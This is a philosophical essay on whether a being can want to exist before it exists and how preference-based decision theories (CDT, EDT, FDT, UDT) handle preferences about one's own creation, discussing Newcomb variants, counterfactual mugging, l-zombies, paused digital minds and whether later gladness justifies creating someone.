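# Wanting to Exist Before One Exists, and What It Means for Preference-Based Decision Theory

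## The question and the decision theory it needs

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its standard problems start with an agent who already exists and has to decide about money, insurance or some other risk. A smaller literature, in academic philosophy and on web forums such as LessWrong, concerns an agent's preferences about its own creation. Can an agent that does not yet exist prefer to be created? If so, how should a preference-based theory of rational choice treat that preference?

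The question comes up in a case from *You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 LessWrong essay. A god called Prometheus has a large set of blueprints for human embryos. For each blueprint, he predicts whether the grown person, if offered two boxes with $100 in each, would take both or only Box B. He creates only the people he expects to take just Box B. His predictions are very good, though not perfect. One of the people he created now faces the boxes, and a trustworthy informant has just told her all this. Taking both boxes would get her $200 instead of $100. Should she leave $100 behind so that Prometheus will have created her?

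That last sentence combines several questions. The first is whether the blueprint wanted anything. While it lay in the pile there was no person, and so perhaps nobody to have a preference about being created. The second is whether the woman at the boxes has a preference to have existed, meaning that she ranks worlds that contain her above worlds that never do. She can have this preference even if no blueprint ever wanted anything, because she exists and can compare ways the world might have gone. The third is whether a decision theory can let this preference affect what she does now, long after Prometheus made his decision. She might be very glad to exist and still see no reason to turn down money.

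Wanting to go on living is different from wanting to have existed in the first place. The essay notes that some people would prefer not to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed, although its author suspects that most of us rate the universe higher for having us in it. Parfit's hitchhiker, a well-known problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, illustrates the difference. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a traveller dying in the desert, whom a driver will rescue only if she expects the traveller to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. The paper sets the cost of death at $1,000,000. The traveller already exists and will die if the driver leaves. If Prometheus files a blueprint away, nobody dies, and philosophers dispute whether anybody loses anything. "Never existing" here always means that nobody creates the agent at any time.

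### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a minimal account of rationality for normative decision theory. The account requires an agent's beliefs and desires to cohere, but leaves aside which desires are appropriate. It therefore allows an agent to prefer to have existed, as long as that preference fits with the agent's other preferences.

The theory starts from a ranking of outcomes. A utility function puts a number on each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. To evaluate an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

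EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives the example of a person with no savings for whom $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1,000, and $3 million a utility of only 1,500. A coin toss for $3 million or nothing then has an expected utility of 750, so this person should take a sure $1 million instead, even though the coin toss pays $1.5 million on average.

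Adding 500 to every utility makes the sure million worth 1,500 and the coin toss 1,250. The gap is still 250, so the choice is the same. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising every utility by a constant c raises the expected utility of every act by c and leaves the ranking of acts unchanged. Multiplying every utility by a positive number also leaves every choice unchanged. Arbital's *Utility function* explains that the numbers convey only the relative size of the intervals between outcomes, such as one interval being 60% as large as another.

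The zero point is therefore arbitrary. Having no money had utility 0 in the first version of the example and 500 in the second, and neither is the true value, so assigning "utility zero" to never existing assumes something about how it ranks against other outcomes. Some agents don't need to assign it a utility at all. The woman at the boxes may have only a conditional preference, for $200 over $100 given that she exists, and no view on whether she should exist, in which case never existing has no place in her ranking.

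### Newcomb's problem

To calculate an act's expected utility, an agent needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that she performs the act. There is more than one way to suppose this, and the formula doesn't specify which to use. Yudkowsky and Soares follow the philosopher James Joyce in treating the rival decision theories as sharing one account of value and differing only in how they make this supposition.

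The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if, and only if, she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. She has already made her prediction and gone. (In this problem and the next two, dollars stand in for utility.)

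An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal consequences are best in expectation. Nothing she does now can change what is in the opaque box. If p is her probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is, so she takes both.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news, given what she already knows. If she learned that she had taken one box, she would assign probability 0.99 to finding the million, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000, so she takes one box.

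Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches the same answer for a different reason. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) briefly defines an FDT agent as one who considers which output of her decision function would lead to the best outcome, whereas the other theories consider her physical act. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, even though neither influences the other. Similarly, the predictor has, in effect, run the agent's calculation in advance. So when the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left the opaque box empty. She compares an expected $990,000 from taking one box with $11,000 from taking both, and takes one, without believing that any signal travels back in time.

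FDT and EDT lead to different choices when a correlation is merely statistical. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows EDT in its simplest form gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning, and so she has no reason to imagine it different when she imagines deciding differently.

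*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first set out updateless decision theory (UDT), which changes what the agent chooses. She picks a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation she might face, that is best by the probabilities she held before observing anything. In Newcomb's problem, she has nothing to observe before she chooses, so she also takes one box.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus on which answer is right, and argues for taking both boxes whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns. Near-perfect prediction, Neal thinks, would require simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as a functionalist about the mind would hold, the agent can't tell whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. Then even causal reasoning favours taking one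 box, because her choice may cause the predictor to fill it. The verdicts on the next two problems assume that the agent sets aside the possibility that she is simulated.

### When both boxes are transparent

Now suppose the agent can see into both boxes and sees that both are full. The predictor put $1,000,000 in Box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in Box A after seeing both boxes full.

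A CDT agent compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. This time an EDT agent does the same, because she can see the million and taking both boxes is no longer evidence that it is missing.

An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She doesn't take the full Box B as given, because whether she sees it full depends on what the predictor expected her to do. If she would take both boxes on finding Box B empty, then being someone who takes only Box B when both are full is worth $990,010 in expectation, and being someone who takes both is worth $11,000. A UDT agent, who compares policies from before she looked, gets the same values.

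Many people find this absurd. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, calls such recommendations insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*, because the million is in plain view and taking both boxes guarantees another $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who reason this way almost always see an empty box. They add that a CDT agent with advance notice of the game would bind herself to take only one box, and ask why it should be irrational to do the same without being bound.

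Both sides calculate correctly. Of two agents facing the same full boxes, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more. But judged from before the prediction, an agent who would take only one box does far better. Schwarz accepts that the second comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but denies that it shows what an agent who can already see the money should do. This version of Newcomb's problem is the closest to Prometheus's game, because the agent knows whether the million is there, much as the woman Prometheus created knows that he created her.

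### The counterfactual mugging

In the transparent problem, the agent who leaves $1,000 behind still gets a million. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, the customary name for an honest and reliable predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would hand over the $100 on tails. She had never heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again. Should she pay?

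Before the toss, the sums favour a policy of paying:

- Pay if asked: ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: $0

After the coin has landed tails, they favour refusing:

- Pay: −$100
- Refuse: $0

Both of the agent's calculations are correct. The policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 because it trades a small loss on one side of the coin for a large gain on the other. She has just learned that the coin landed on the losing side, and she could have received the gain only if it had landed the other way.

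CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once Omega has asked, but both would have committed to paying if given the chance early enough. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an EDT agent would commit at any time before she learns how the coin fell. A CDT agent would commit only before Omega examines her to make its prediction, because after that, committing can no longer cause Omega to predict that she'll pay. Both agents would therefore commit in advance to a payment they would refuse to make when asked, which decision theorists call dynamic inconsistency.

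A UDT agent pays. In Wei Dai's treatment, she keeps a weight of one half on each side of the coin, even after seeing how it landed, and picks the response that does best across the two. An FDT agent also pays, because she acts as she would ideally have committed herself to act.

| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, both full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both | Takes both | Refuses |
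| EDT | Takes one | Takes both | Refuses |
| FDT | Takes one | Takes one | Pays |
| UDT | Takes one | Takes one | Pays |

FDT and UDT are closely related and agree in all three problems. An FDT agent traces what depends on the output of her decision function, while a UDT agent works out consequences more as EDT does, but from her earlier probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses whole policies. An example on LessWrong shows why this can matter. Someone shows the agent the result of a coin toss and offers her $10 or $20, after simulating what she would say had the coin landed the other way. If the two answers differ, she gets nothing. An agent who settles each answer separately may say $10 because she expects that she would also say $10 had the coin landed the other way, whereas an agent who chooses both answers together says $20 in both cases.

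Both theories have unfinished foundations. An FDT agent must imagine a mathematical function giving an output other than its actual one, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such an impossibility. Schwarz doubts that this reasoning can use ordinary probabilities.

It is also unclear which earlier probabilities UDT should use. A reader replying to Nesov imagined another being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to exactly the people who would have refused Omega. If the agent might meet either one, then on Nesov's figures paying Omega is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one in three. Applying UDT therefore requires specifying the chances before the agent knew anything, and whether the agent should pay can depend on them.

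A UDT agent sets aside even the observation that she exists, so she reasons from probabilities that include some chance that she never exists. Nobody needs to have held those probabilities, because she can work them out afterwards, just as someone can work out after a lottery draw what a ticket was worth before it. A want that comes before existence is harder to reconstruct afterwards, because a want seems to require someone who has it at the time.

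## Whether anything can want before it exists

The argument against wants that come before existence is short enough to write out in full:

1. A want needs someone who has it at the time.
2. Before an agent's creation, there is no such agent.
3. So no agent wants its own creation beforehand.

If this is right, none of the blueprints in Prometheus's pile wanted him to pick it. Anyone who disagrees has to show either that a want can exist without anyone having it, or that someone is there to have it before the creation.

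### Wants that nobody has

Leibniz came close to describing a want that no existing thing has. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things*, he wrote that all possible things strain for existence in proportion to how much reality they contain, just as heavy things strain to descend in proportion to their weight. Interpreters disagree about how literally he meant this. Blank's *Striving Possibles and Leibniz's Cognitivist Theory of Volition* describes two readings. On the metaphorical reading, only God's will brings anything into existence, so the striving is God's. On the literal reading, God gives possible things causal powers of their own.

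On the literal reading, something that doesn't yet exist would push towards existence, but it still wouldn't want to exist. Leibniz himself compares the push to that of falling weights, which move downward without preferring to. He also wrote, in notes on a letter from the theologian Antoine Arnauld, that purely possible things have no reality apart from the one they have in God's understanding. That makes them roughly like Prometheus's blueprints, which are the plans of somebody else who does exist.

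Rights offer a closer parallel, because some philosophers think a right can exist without a holder. David Benatar has argued that every life is bad in some way and that people therefore have a duty not to procreate. Gallegos, in *Problems And Solutions For A Hypothetical Right Not To Exist*, concludes that, given a view of personhood centred on experience, there could be a right not to exist even if nobody ever existed to hold it. Even if Gallegos is correct, a want is a state of whoever has it, whereas a right can consist largely in what other people owe. If a couple must not conceive a child because of what the child would go through, the duty belongs to the couple, who already exist.

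The wishes of the dead don't show that an agent can want something before it exists, though they look like a better counterexample. If a man leaves instructions for his garden and his daughter follows them for twenty years after he dies, she has a reason to respect his wish even though he no longer holds it. But he formed that wish while he was alive, and an agent whom nobody has created yet has had no chance to form one.

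A person can have a want at one time about events at another, as when a woman wishes that her parents had met sooner. Mati Roy (2020), in *Can you have an egoistic preference about your own birth?*, doubts that a self-interested preference can be about one's own birth, because being born isn't something that happens to a person, and things start happening to her only afterwards. One reply was that someone can coherently want a time traveller to erase her from history, even if nobody could ever do it. The reply seems right, since people want plenty of impossible things. But she exists when she wants this, so the example doesn't support the idea of wants before existence.

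### Future people

The other solution is to find someone who is already real before the creation. Many philosophers hold that past, present and future things are equally real, and that "now" picks out a position in time much as "here" picks out a position in space. On that view, the woman at Prometheus's boxes is real even while her blueprint is in the pile, although she lives later.

Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, consider it almost as contestable to posit people who don't exist yet but will as to posit people who never exist. Even if the person Prometheus creates is real before he creates her, her wants still have dates. On this view, the sinking of the Titanic is as real as the present, but it still happened in 1912. Similarly, if she first thinks about her creation when she is thirty, she is glad of it at thirty, three decades after Prometheus chose.

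Nobody ever grows from the blueprints that Prometheus files away, so nobody ever wants to have come from one. This also makes it awkward for Prometheus to treat future wants as requests. Whichever blueprint he picks, the resulting person will be glad he picked it, and the people he could have made instead will never have wanted anything. The wants he can consult therefore depend on the decision he hoped they would help him make.

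### Merely possible people

In *Inclusive Ethics* (2017), the philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that a person who never exists is still a merely possible being, and that never existing is worse for such a being than existing with a good life. He starts from two premises that he calls incontestable. The first is that nothing is good or bad in itself for a being who has never existed. The second is that it is worse for a being if nothing is good or bad for it than if things are good for it overall.

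As Bykvist and Campbell point out, the comparison in the second of these sentences goes wrong as it stands. It says that one fact is worse for a being than another fact, but the two can't both be facts. So they rebuild the argument around states of affairs:

- For a merely possible being, not existing is neither good nor bad overall.
- Anything that is neither good nor bad overall for a being is worse for it than something that is good for it overall.
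- So for a merely possible being, not existing is worse than an existence that is good for it.

This version is valid, but "neither good nor bad" can describe two different situations. Water at zero degrees has a temperature that is neither positive nor negative, and it is colder than water at five degrees. The number seven has neither a positive nor a negative temperature because it has no temperature at all, so it isn't colder than anything. Persson's argument works only if never existing is like the water. Bykvist and Campbell think that it may be like the number, and that Persson gives no argument that value works differently from temperature, weight or height.

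Bykvist and Campbell also doubt that there are any merely possible beings for whom things could be worse. Persson infers that such beings exist, in one sense of the word, from the fact that some beings might begin to exist in the future. But the pope might have two children, and it doesn't seem to follow that there are two possible children of the pope. The Barcan formula, a principle of modal logic, would justify the inference. According to the formula, if there could be something with a certain feature, then there is something that could have that feature. Philosophers dispute the formula, and Persson told Bykvist and Campbell that he hadn't meant to rely on it.

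Even if there are merely possible beings, it is hard to identify one of them with a particular person. Bykvist and Campbell imagine Tommy, a child with a painful condition whose whole life is miserable. Persson seems committed to saying that it would have been better for Tommy never to exist, because things would then have been neutral for some merely possible being. If that being is Tommy, then Tommy could have been something with no location and no causal powers, although being concrete seems essential to a flesh-and-blood child. If it isn't Tommy, then its situation has no bearing on how things would have been for him, since he would not have been around in any sense.

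Persson also argues by analogy. An infant born without the capacity for consciousness has a life that is neither good nor bad for it, and he thinks this is clearly worse for the infant than a good conscious life. A merely possible being lacks consciousness too, so he draws the same conclusion about it. Bykvist and Campbell answer that the infant is at least a living animal, so it is more plausible that the infant can be better or worse off. The mere possibility that a being becomes a living animal doesn't give it the capacity to become one, just as you lack the capacity to jump to the moon even though you do so in some possible world.

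I find Bykvist and Campbell's case against Persson persuasive, but for the question of wanting it hardly matters who wins.

Someone can have an interest in something without wanting it, as a newborn baby has an interest in being vaccinated. Persson's analogy depends on merely possible beings resembling an infant who can't be conscious of anything, and such an infant may have interests but has no wants. So even if Persson is right that the people in the filed-away blueprints lose out, it doesn't follow that any of them wanted Prometheus to choose differently.

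### Programs that nobody runs

Unlike a merely possible person, a blueprint in the pile exists. If it is detailed enough, it might completely describe how the grown woman would think.

Benja Fallenstein, writing on LessWrong, called a mind that exists only in this way an "l-zombie" (the "l" is for "logical"). An l-zombie is a Turing machine, an idealised mathematical program, that would work through a particular human being's thoughts if anyone ran it, but nobody ever does. It has no body, unlike the philosophical zombie, which is an ordinary human body, brain included, that walks and talks without being conscious. The idea assumes that computable processes produce human behaviour, and that these processes produce experience only when something physical carries them out.

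Fallenstein suspects there are no l-zombies. If the universe is infinite, or there are enough other universes, every possible human brain probably exists somewhere. But nobody can be certain of that, and the idea of l-zombies is useful even if none exist.

A program has a definite output whether or not it ever runs, just as the googolth digit of pi has a definite value although nobody has worked it out. So if the blueprint contains a program for the woman's mind, it is already a fact that she would say yes if asked whether she exists and whether she wants to. This is the strongest argument that the pile contains a want, because her answers are specific to her and settled before Prometheus acts.

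The difficulty is in the words "would say". A working calculator that nobody ever switches on never displays the sum of six and nine. One of Fallenstein's readers pointed out that describing an l-zombie as wrongly believing that it is conscious takes the belief from a world in which the program runs and the lack of consciousness from a world in which it doesn't. The belief is true in the first world and absent from the second. The same goes for wanting. "The program wants to exist, and doesn't" takes the wanting from one world and the non-existence from another, but the two never occur in the same world.

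Fallenstein was more concerned with how we can know that we aren't l-zombies ourselves, since an l-zombie would say "I am conscious, so I can't be an l-zombie" just as firmly as anyone else. Fallenstein's provisional answer was to keep reasoning that way. The l-zombies who would reason that way would be wrong, but nobody experiences their mistakes, and whenever someone does experience the thought, it is true.

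In a short LessWrong post, haskallcurry uses l-zombies to draw the stronger conclusion that no algorithm, including a large language model, can be conscious, but concedes that the argument is still vague. A more modest version holds up better. The program's output includes the sentence "I want to exist" whether or not anything runs the program, so having this output can't show that anyone wants anything.

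### Whether predicting a program means running it

All this assumes that the program stays in the pile. But Prometheus has to find out what the woman would do at the boxes. If he can do this only by running her mind, someone with wants exists before he officially creates her. Fallenstein's readers argued about this at length.

One of these readers imagined a text conversation with a program that supposedly isn't running. A go-between works out how the program would answer each question and sends that answer back. The questioner gets a complete conversation, and it is hard to see what running the program would have added. The same reader imagined a man who denies having a JavaScript interpreter on his computer. He does have software that works out what a piece of JavaScript would output if something ran it and then displays the result, which makes that software an interpreter.

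Other readers replied that a predictor often needs much less information. Someone who sees a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can guess, without seeing its code, that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. It is sometimes possible to prove that a program will never stop, which nobody could establish by running it. And someone who has read a person's forum posts about the counterfactual mugging may have a good idea of whether that person would pay Omega, even though no version of the person has ever faced that decision.

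The two sides disagree less than it seems. The readers who defended prediction mostly accepted that an analysis detailed enough to reproduce every state the program would pass through amounts to running it. They denied only that Omega needs that much detail. Whether the agent has already been run therefore depends on how the predictor works. A Prometheus who has only noticed that people with a certain gene tend to take one box hasn't run anyone. But if Neal is right that near-perfect prediction would require simulating the agent's thoughts, a near-perfect Prometheus has run a great many people, including some he then decided not to create.

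Even if Prometheus simulates the woman and the simulation is conscious, that would not be a case of wanting something before existing. The simulation may well want him to pick the blueprint, but it already exists while it runs, and it wants to carry on, or to have a body, or for someone very like it to live a full life. Philosophers could argue about whether the woman who later grows up is the same person. If she is, she already existed during the simulation. If she isn't, then somebody else wanted her to exist, as parents often want a child.

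Some writers deny that running a program makes any difference. In the LessWrong essay *An unsimulated simulation*, an alien called Bob writes a program that simulates a universe, and a conscious being called Alice evolves inside it. Bob needn't know that she is there, so what makes her exist must be the information in his computer. Compressing the file shouldn't matter, provided that something could unpack it again. But if the program is deterministic, its starting state already fixes every later one, and so counts as a compressed version of Alice. So she existed as soon as he loaded the program. By the same reasoning, Bob could do without the computer and write the program on paper, along with a description of a machine to run it. The essay finally removes Bob too, assuming that programs, like numbers, existed before anyone wrote them down.

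Its author calls the conclusion about paper absurd but accepts it. The weak step is probably the one about compression. If someone could recover Alice's thoughts from the starting state, then that state contains enough information to produce them, but it doesn't follow that anyone is thinking them. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that a physical system implements a computation only if it would also have responded correctly in situations that never came up, which rules out reading a computation into an arbitrary rock. The author replies that this condition restricts physical systems, and that by the end of the argument there is only a program. But the dispute is about whether a program can have experiences without a physical system.

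But if the essay is right that running a program makes no difference to whether the person it describes exists, then Alice and everyone else a program could describe exist without anyone creating them, so Prometheus has nobody to create. There is no time before Alice's existence at which she could want to exist. The blueprints have wants on this view only because they are already people.

*Suffering of the nonexistent*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends moral concern for beings that don't exist, including logically impossible ones, on the grounds that the line between what exists and what doesn't is arbitrary and exists only in our minds. Its author admits to having no worked-out way of weighing such beings against each other. This is a serious gap when it comes to wants, because for every possible mind that would want someone to create it, there is another, otherwise just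 like it, that would want nobody to. If all of them count and we have no way to weigh them, we can't use their wants to decide what to create.

### Preferences on paper

A blueprint for an agent can specify only its utility function. Suppose an engineer writes one for an agent she might build, assigning 10 to any world in which somebody builds the agent and 0 to any other world. Does the paper contain a preference for being built, or only a description of one?

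There is a case for calling the function on the paper a preference. A preference determines whether one thing ranks above another, and the function does this exactly as it would inside a working agent. We can also reason about other properties of people who don't exist. For example, an engineer can work out what a hypothetical person would weigh and design a bridge that would hold her.

But the bridge carries no load until somebody walks on it. Likewise, officials don't count the votes of people who were never born, even when it is obvious how they would have voted. One can reply that whether to count a vote is a separate question from whom the vote is for. That is true, and the same distinction applies to the engineer's sheet of paper. The paper fixes what the agent would prefer, but it doesn't follow that anything has that preference before the agent exists.

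The numbers on the sheet also represent a preference for being built only by convention. Someone who read them as penalties to be minimised would take the same sheet to describe an agent that would rather not be built. In a working agent, the way it chooses determines which reading is right, but on paper only the engineer's habits of notation do.

Another of Roy's examples suggests the same thing. Roy imagines creating a mind that wants only to create a flower, which it will never be able to do. The mind has no preference about its own existence, and Roy asks whether it is bad to have created it. A reader answered that it is, because creating the mind creates a preference that nothing can satisfy. This answer seems natural, and it makes sense only if the preference didn't exist before the mind did. If a design already had the wants it described, somebody would have had an unsatisfied want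 to create a flower from the moment Roy thought of the example.

### The mind on pause

Roy also raises the harder case of a complete mind that has been stored but never started, perhaps as a digital mind on pause. It has had no experiences, but unlike a utility function on a sheet of paper, it has everything it needs to choose and act, and someone could start it at any moment. Would preference utilitarians, who judge actions by how well they satisfy preferences, care about what it wants?

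The paused mind's dispositions might seem to count as wants, because a sleeping person's do. A sleeping woman still wants her children to be safe, even though she isn't thinking about it, because she is disposed to think and act in certain ways when she wakes. The paused mind has similar dispositions. The main difference is that she formed hers by living and will soon use them again, while nobody has ever woken the paused mind or ever will.

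A reader of Roy's question saw a problem with relying on dispositions. If a mind has a preference whenever running it in a certain way would make that preference conscious, we need to say which ways count. Rewiring the mind first presumably doesn't, but it is less clear whether drugs, brain stimulation or dreams do. If they do, all of us have countless preferences that we have never been aware of, because nobody has ever put our brains into the right state. The reader would give no weight to preferences that never become conscious, and so none to those of a mind that nobody ever runs.

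*Why only conscious preferences matter*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports a similar view by defining a preference's strength as how strongly the entity tends to pay attention to it. The wish to stay alive is strong because danger seizes a person's attention, and in an entity with no attention mechanism every preference has a strength of zero. This account works well for a sheet of paper, but its implications are less clear for the paused mind, which has an attention mechanism that isn't operating. Whether that mind "tends" to attend to anything depends on the original problem of whether a tendency can exist without ever showing itself.

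There may be no sharp line between a mind that exists and one that doesn't yet. A paused digital mind is a file, which is not so different from a very complete blueprint beside a machine that could build from it. Those who think dispositions are enough for wanting will say the paused mind wants things, and those who think wanting requires experience will say it doesn't.

The argument from the start of this section holds whether or not the paused mind wants anything. If it does, it already exists. It might want somebody to start it, as a patient might go under anaesthetic wanting to wake up, but that isn't the same as wanting someone to create it. If it doesn't want anything, it isn't a counterexample.

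### What a predictor can use

The blueprints are still useful to Prometheus. Some of them would produce a person who would take one box. This is true before he picks any, and he can act on it even though the person who would make that choice does not exist yet.

In Fallenstein's variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, Omega tells the agent and asks her to choose whether it creates a friendly AI, meaning one that would be very good for humanity, or destroys humanity. If it lands tails, Omega doesn't ask. It creates the friendly AI if it predicts that she would have chosen destruction on heads, and destroys humanity if it predicts that she would have chosen the AI.

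An agent who would choose the AI on heads therefore gives humanity a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival, and an agent who would choose destruction gives it a 999 in 1,000 chance. Suppose that the coin lands tails and that Omega can make its prediction without simulating the agent. Nobody ever hears Omega announce heads, so the version of the agent who would hear it is an l-zombie, but humanity's survival still depends on what that version would say.

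Fallenstein concludes that if the agent ever hears that the coin has landed heads, she should choose destruction and be deeply sad about it. Knowing that her policy was likely to save everyone would not comfort her, because she would be conscious of choosing only in the case where it hadn't. In the far likelier case, humanity is saved by an answer that nobody gives, so nobody can feel pleased about having given it.

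Prometheus could use the same kind of fact about gladness and create only the people in his pile who would be glad to have existed. He could be right about every one of them, and they would be pleased with his decision once they existed. But he would not be granting anyone's wish, since no one would have had one when he chose.

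## Being glad to exist, and what that proves about creation

Once Prometheus has created someone, that person has wants, and some of them may concern her own existence. The woman at the boxes may want to go on living, want her life to go well if she has one, or want to have existed at all.

### Conditional and categorical desires

Bernard Williams explained part of the difference between these wants in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay on death and immortality, by noting that some desires are conditional on being alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of a person who wants to keep wearing youthful clothes if they live into their nineties. That desire gives them no reason to reach ninety, and if they die at seventy, they haven't missed out on the clothes.

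Williams called a desire categorical if it isn't conditional on being alive. A historian who wants to finish her book has a reason to stay alive, because she can't finish it otherwise. Williams thought that death is bad for people because it frustrates desires like hers, and that life becomes pointless without them. His example is Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at 42 for three hundred years. By then she has run out of categorical desires, is bored with everything, and refuses another dose.

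The historian can want to finish her book whether or not she is glad to have been born. There are three outcomes to compare: she finishes the book, she dies with it half written, or she never exists. She prefers finishing to dying halfway, so suppose the utilities of those outcomes are 10 and 2. That preference doesn't determine the utility of never existing. If it is 0, she is glad to have existed even if she dies tomorrow. If it is 5, she is glad only if she finishes. If it is 15, she would rather never have existed, but she still wants to finish the book. She will take the same medicine and work the same hours in all three cases, because never having existed isn't among her everyday options (Prometheus's game may be an exception).

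One could object that the desire does fix the missing number. The historian wants it to be true that she finishes the book. In a world without her it isn't true, so that world should rank no higher than the one in which she dies halfway. The objection would be right if she wanted the world to contain a book she had finished, and some people do want something like that. But people often want to finish a thing only because they have started it. A man who has borrowed money from his sister may want to live long enough to repay her. His desire is categorical, since it gives him a reason to look after his health. Yet he may wish he had never borrowed the money, and if he had never existed, he would have left no debt unpaid.

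The opposite combination is possible too. Elina might be very glad of her first hundred years and still pour the elixir away.

### Roy's argument about birth

The historian might also have a preference about her own creation that has nothing to do with her projects. In *Can you have an egoistic preference about your own birth?*, Roy argues that she can't have one on her own behalf. For simplicity, Roy imagines an adult who comes into existence all at once. The argument can be set out like this:

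1. A self-interested preference is about how one's future goes, or how it should have gone from some earlier point in one's life.
2. Coming into existence is never in anyone's future, because things start happening to a person only once she is there.
3. So nobody can have a self-interested preference about coming into existence.

Roy considers someone who hates being alive and would want to die as soon as she was born. She would find two minutes of life twice as bad as one, so she objects to every minute of living equally rather than to being born. Roy later allowed that a mind might care more about avoiding its first experience than about avoiding any number of later ones. In practice, this is almost the same as not wanting to be born, except that such a mind wouldn't object to somebody storing a complete image of it and never running it.

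Seth Nicholson made the reply about the time traveller, and pointed out that people also want to live for ever, whether or not they can. Roy answered that the traveller would arrive too late, because if there is some "meta-time" in which the journey back comes after your life, you had already existed when the traveller set off.

Roy's answer may be right about time machines, but Nicholson's argument doesn't require one. A woman can wish that her parents had never met. Her wish involves no time travel, and so no earlier version of history in which she has already lived.

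Immortality is the weaker of Nicholson's examples, because somebody who wants to live for ever still wants something about her future, as the first premise requires. The wish never to have existed is clear but isn't about any part of the person's life, so it refutes the first premise, at least if "self-interested" only means "about oneself". It doesn't refute the second premise, because someone with this wish can agree that her birth didn't happen to anyone who already existed and still wish that it had never taken place.

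If "self-interested" instead means "for one's own benefit", Roy's conclusion may still hold, depending on whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Decision theory can represent her preference without an answer to that question, since a utility function ranks outcomes without recording whom they benefit. Roy also accepts that people can have altruistic preferences against creating other minds. Someone who has such a preference because he thinks the world has too many people could reasonably apply it to his own creation as well.

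### Whether later gladness is a reason to create

So the woman at the boxes can be glad that Prometheus picked her blueprint. Could he have cited her future gladness as his reason for picking it?

Someone's future gladness is often a reason to act now. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient partly because the patient will be glad of it later. But if the surgeon does nothing, there is still a patient, who will wake up with the injury or not wake up at all. If Prometheus leaves a blueprint unused, the creature it describes never exists, so there is no one in the patient's position.

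*Preferences*, a collection of essays edited by Fehige and Wessels (1998), opens by quoting the philosopher William James, among others. James thought the only possible reason anything ought to exist is that somebody actually desires it. The woman's gladness doesn't meet this standard, because she had no desire to exist while Prometheus could still decide whether to create her.

The woman will want to have existed only if Prometheus creates her, so her gladness can't show that he would have left some want unsatisfied by choosing differently. People do act on desires they only expect to have, as when they buy food today because they will be hungry tomorrow, but they will be hungry whether or not they go shopping.

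If Prometheus creates a man who wishes he had never been created, Prometheus frustrates a want that would not otherwise have existed. A creator who cares about avoiding frustrated wants therefore has a reason not to create people who will regret existing, but no matching reason to create people who will be glad to exist.

### Gladness by design

A further problem arises if the creator can decide how her creatures will feel about having been made. Suppose an engineer needs creatures to scrub sewers for ten years. The work is painful, and she can't change that. But she can set a dial that determines whether each creature will be glad or sorry that she made it, and the setting has no other effect on its life. If gladness were enough to justify creating a creature, she could justify making one for any life at all by turning the dial.

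Gladness to exist is normally evidence about a life because it depends on how the life goes. If a woman's illness had been worse, or her marriage unhappier, she might not have been glad to exist. The sewer creature would be glad whatever happened to it, so its gladness is no evidence that its life is good, just as a thermometer stuck at twenty degrees is no evidence that the room is warm, even when the room happens to be at twenty degrees. People's gladness can be doubted for the same reason. Members of a cult are often glad that the cult recruited them, but if the cult would have made them glad anyway, their gladness is weak evidence that joining was good for them.

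The essay *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* discusses a similar problem for preference utilitarians, who want people's attitudes to match the world and can achieve this by changing either the world or the attitudes. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, we would normally offer her the apple rather than make her prefer the banana. One reason not to change Ann's tastes is that she already has some. The sewer creature had none before the engineer built it, so the engineer didn't override anything it wanted. The flaw in her justification is that she treats a feature she chose for the creature as evidence about its life.

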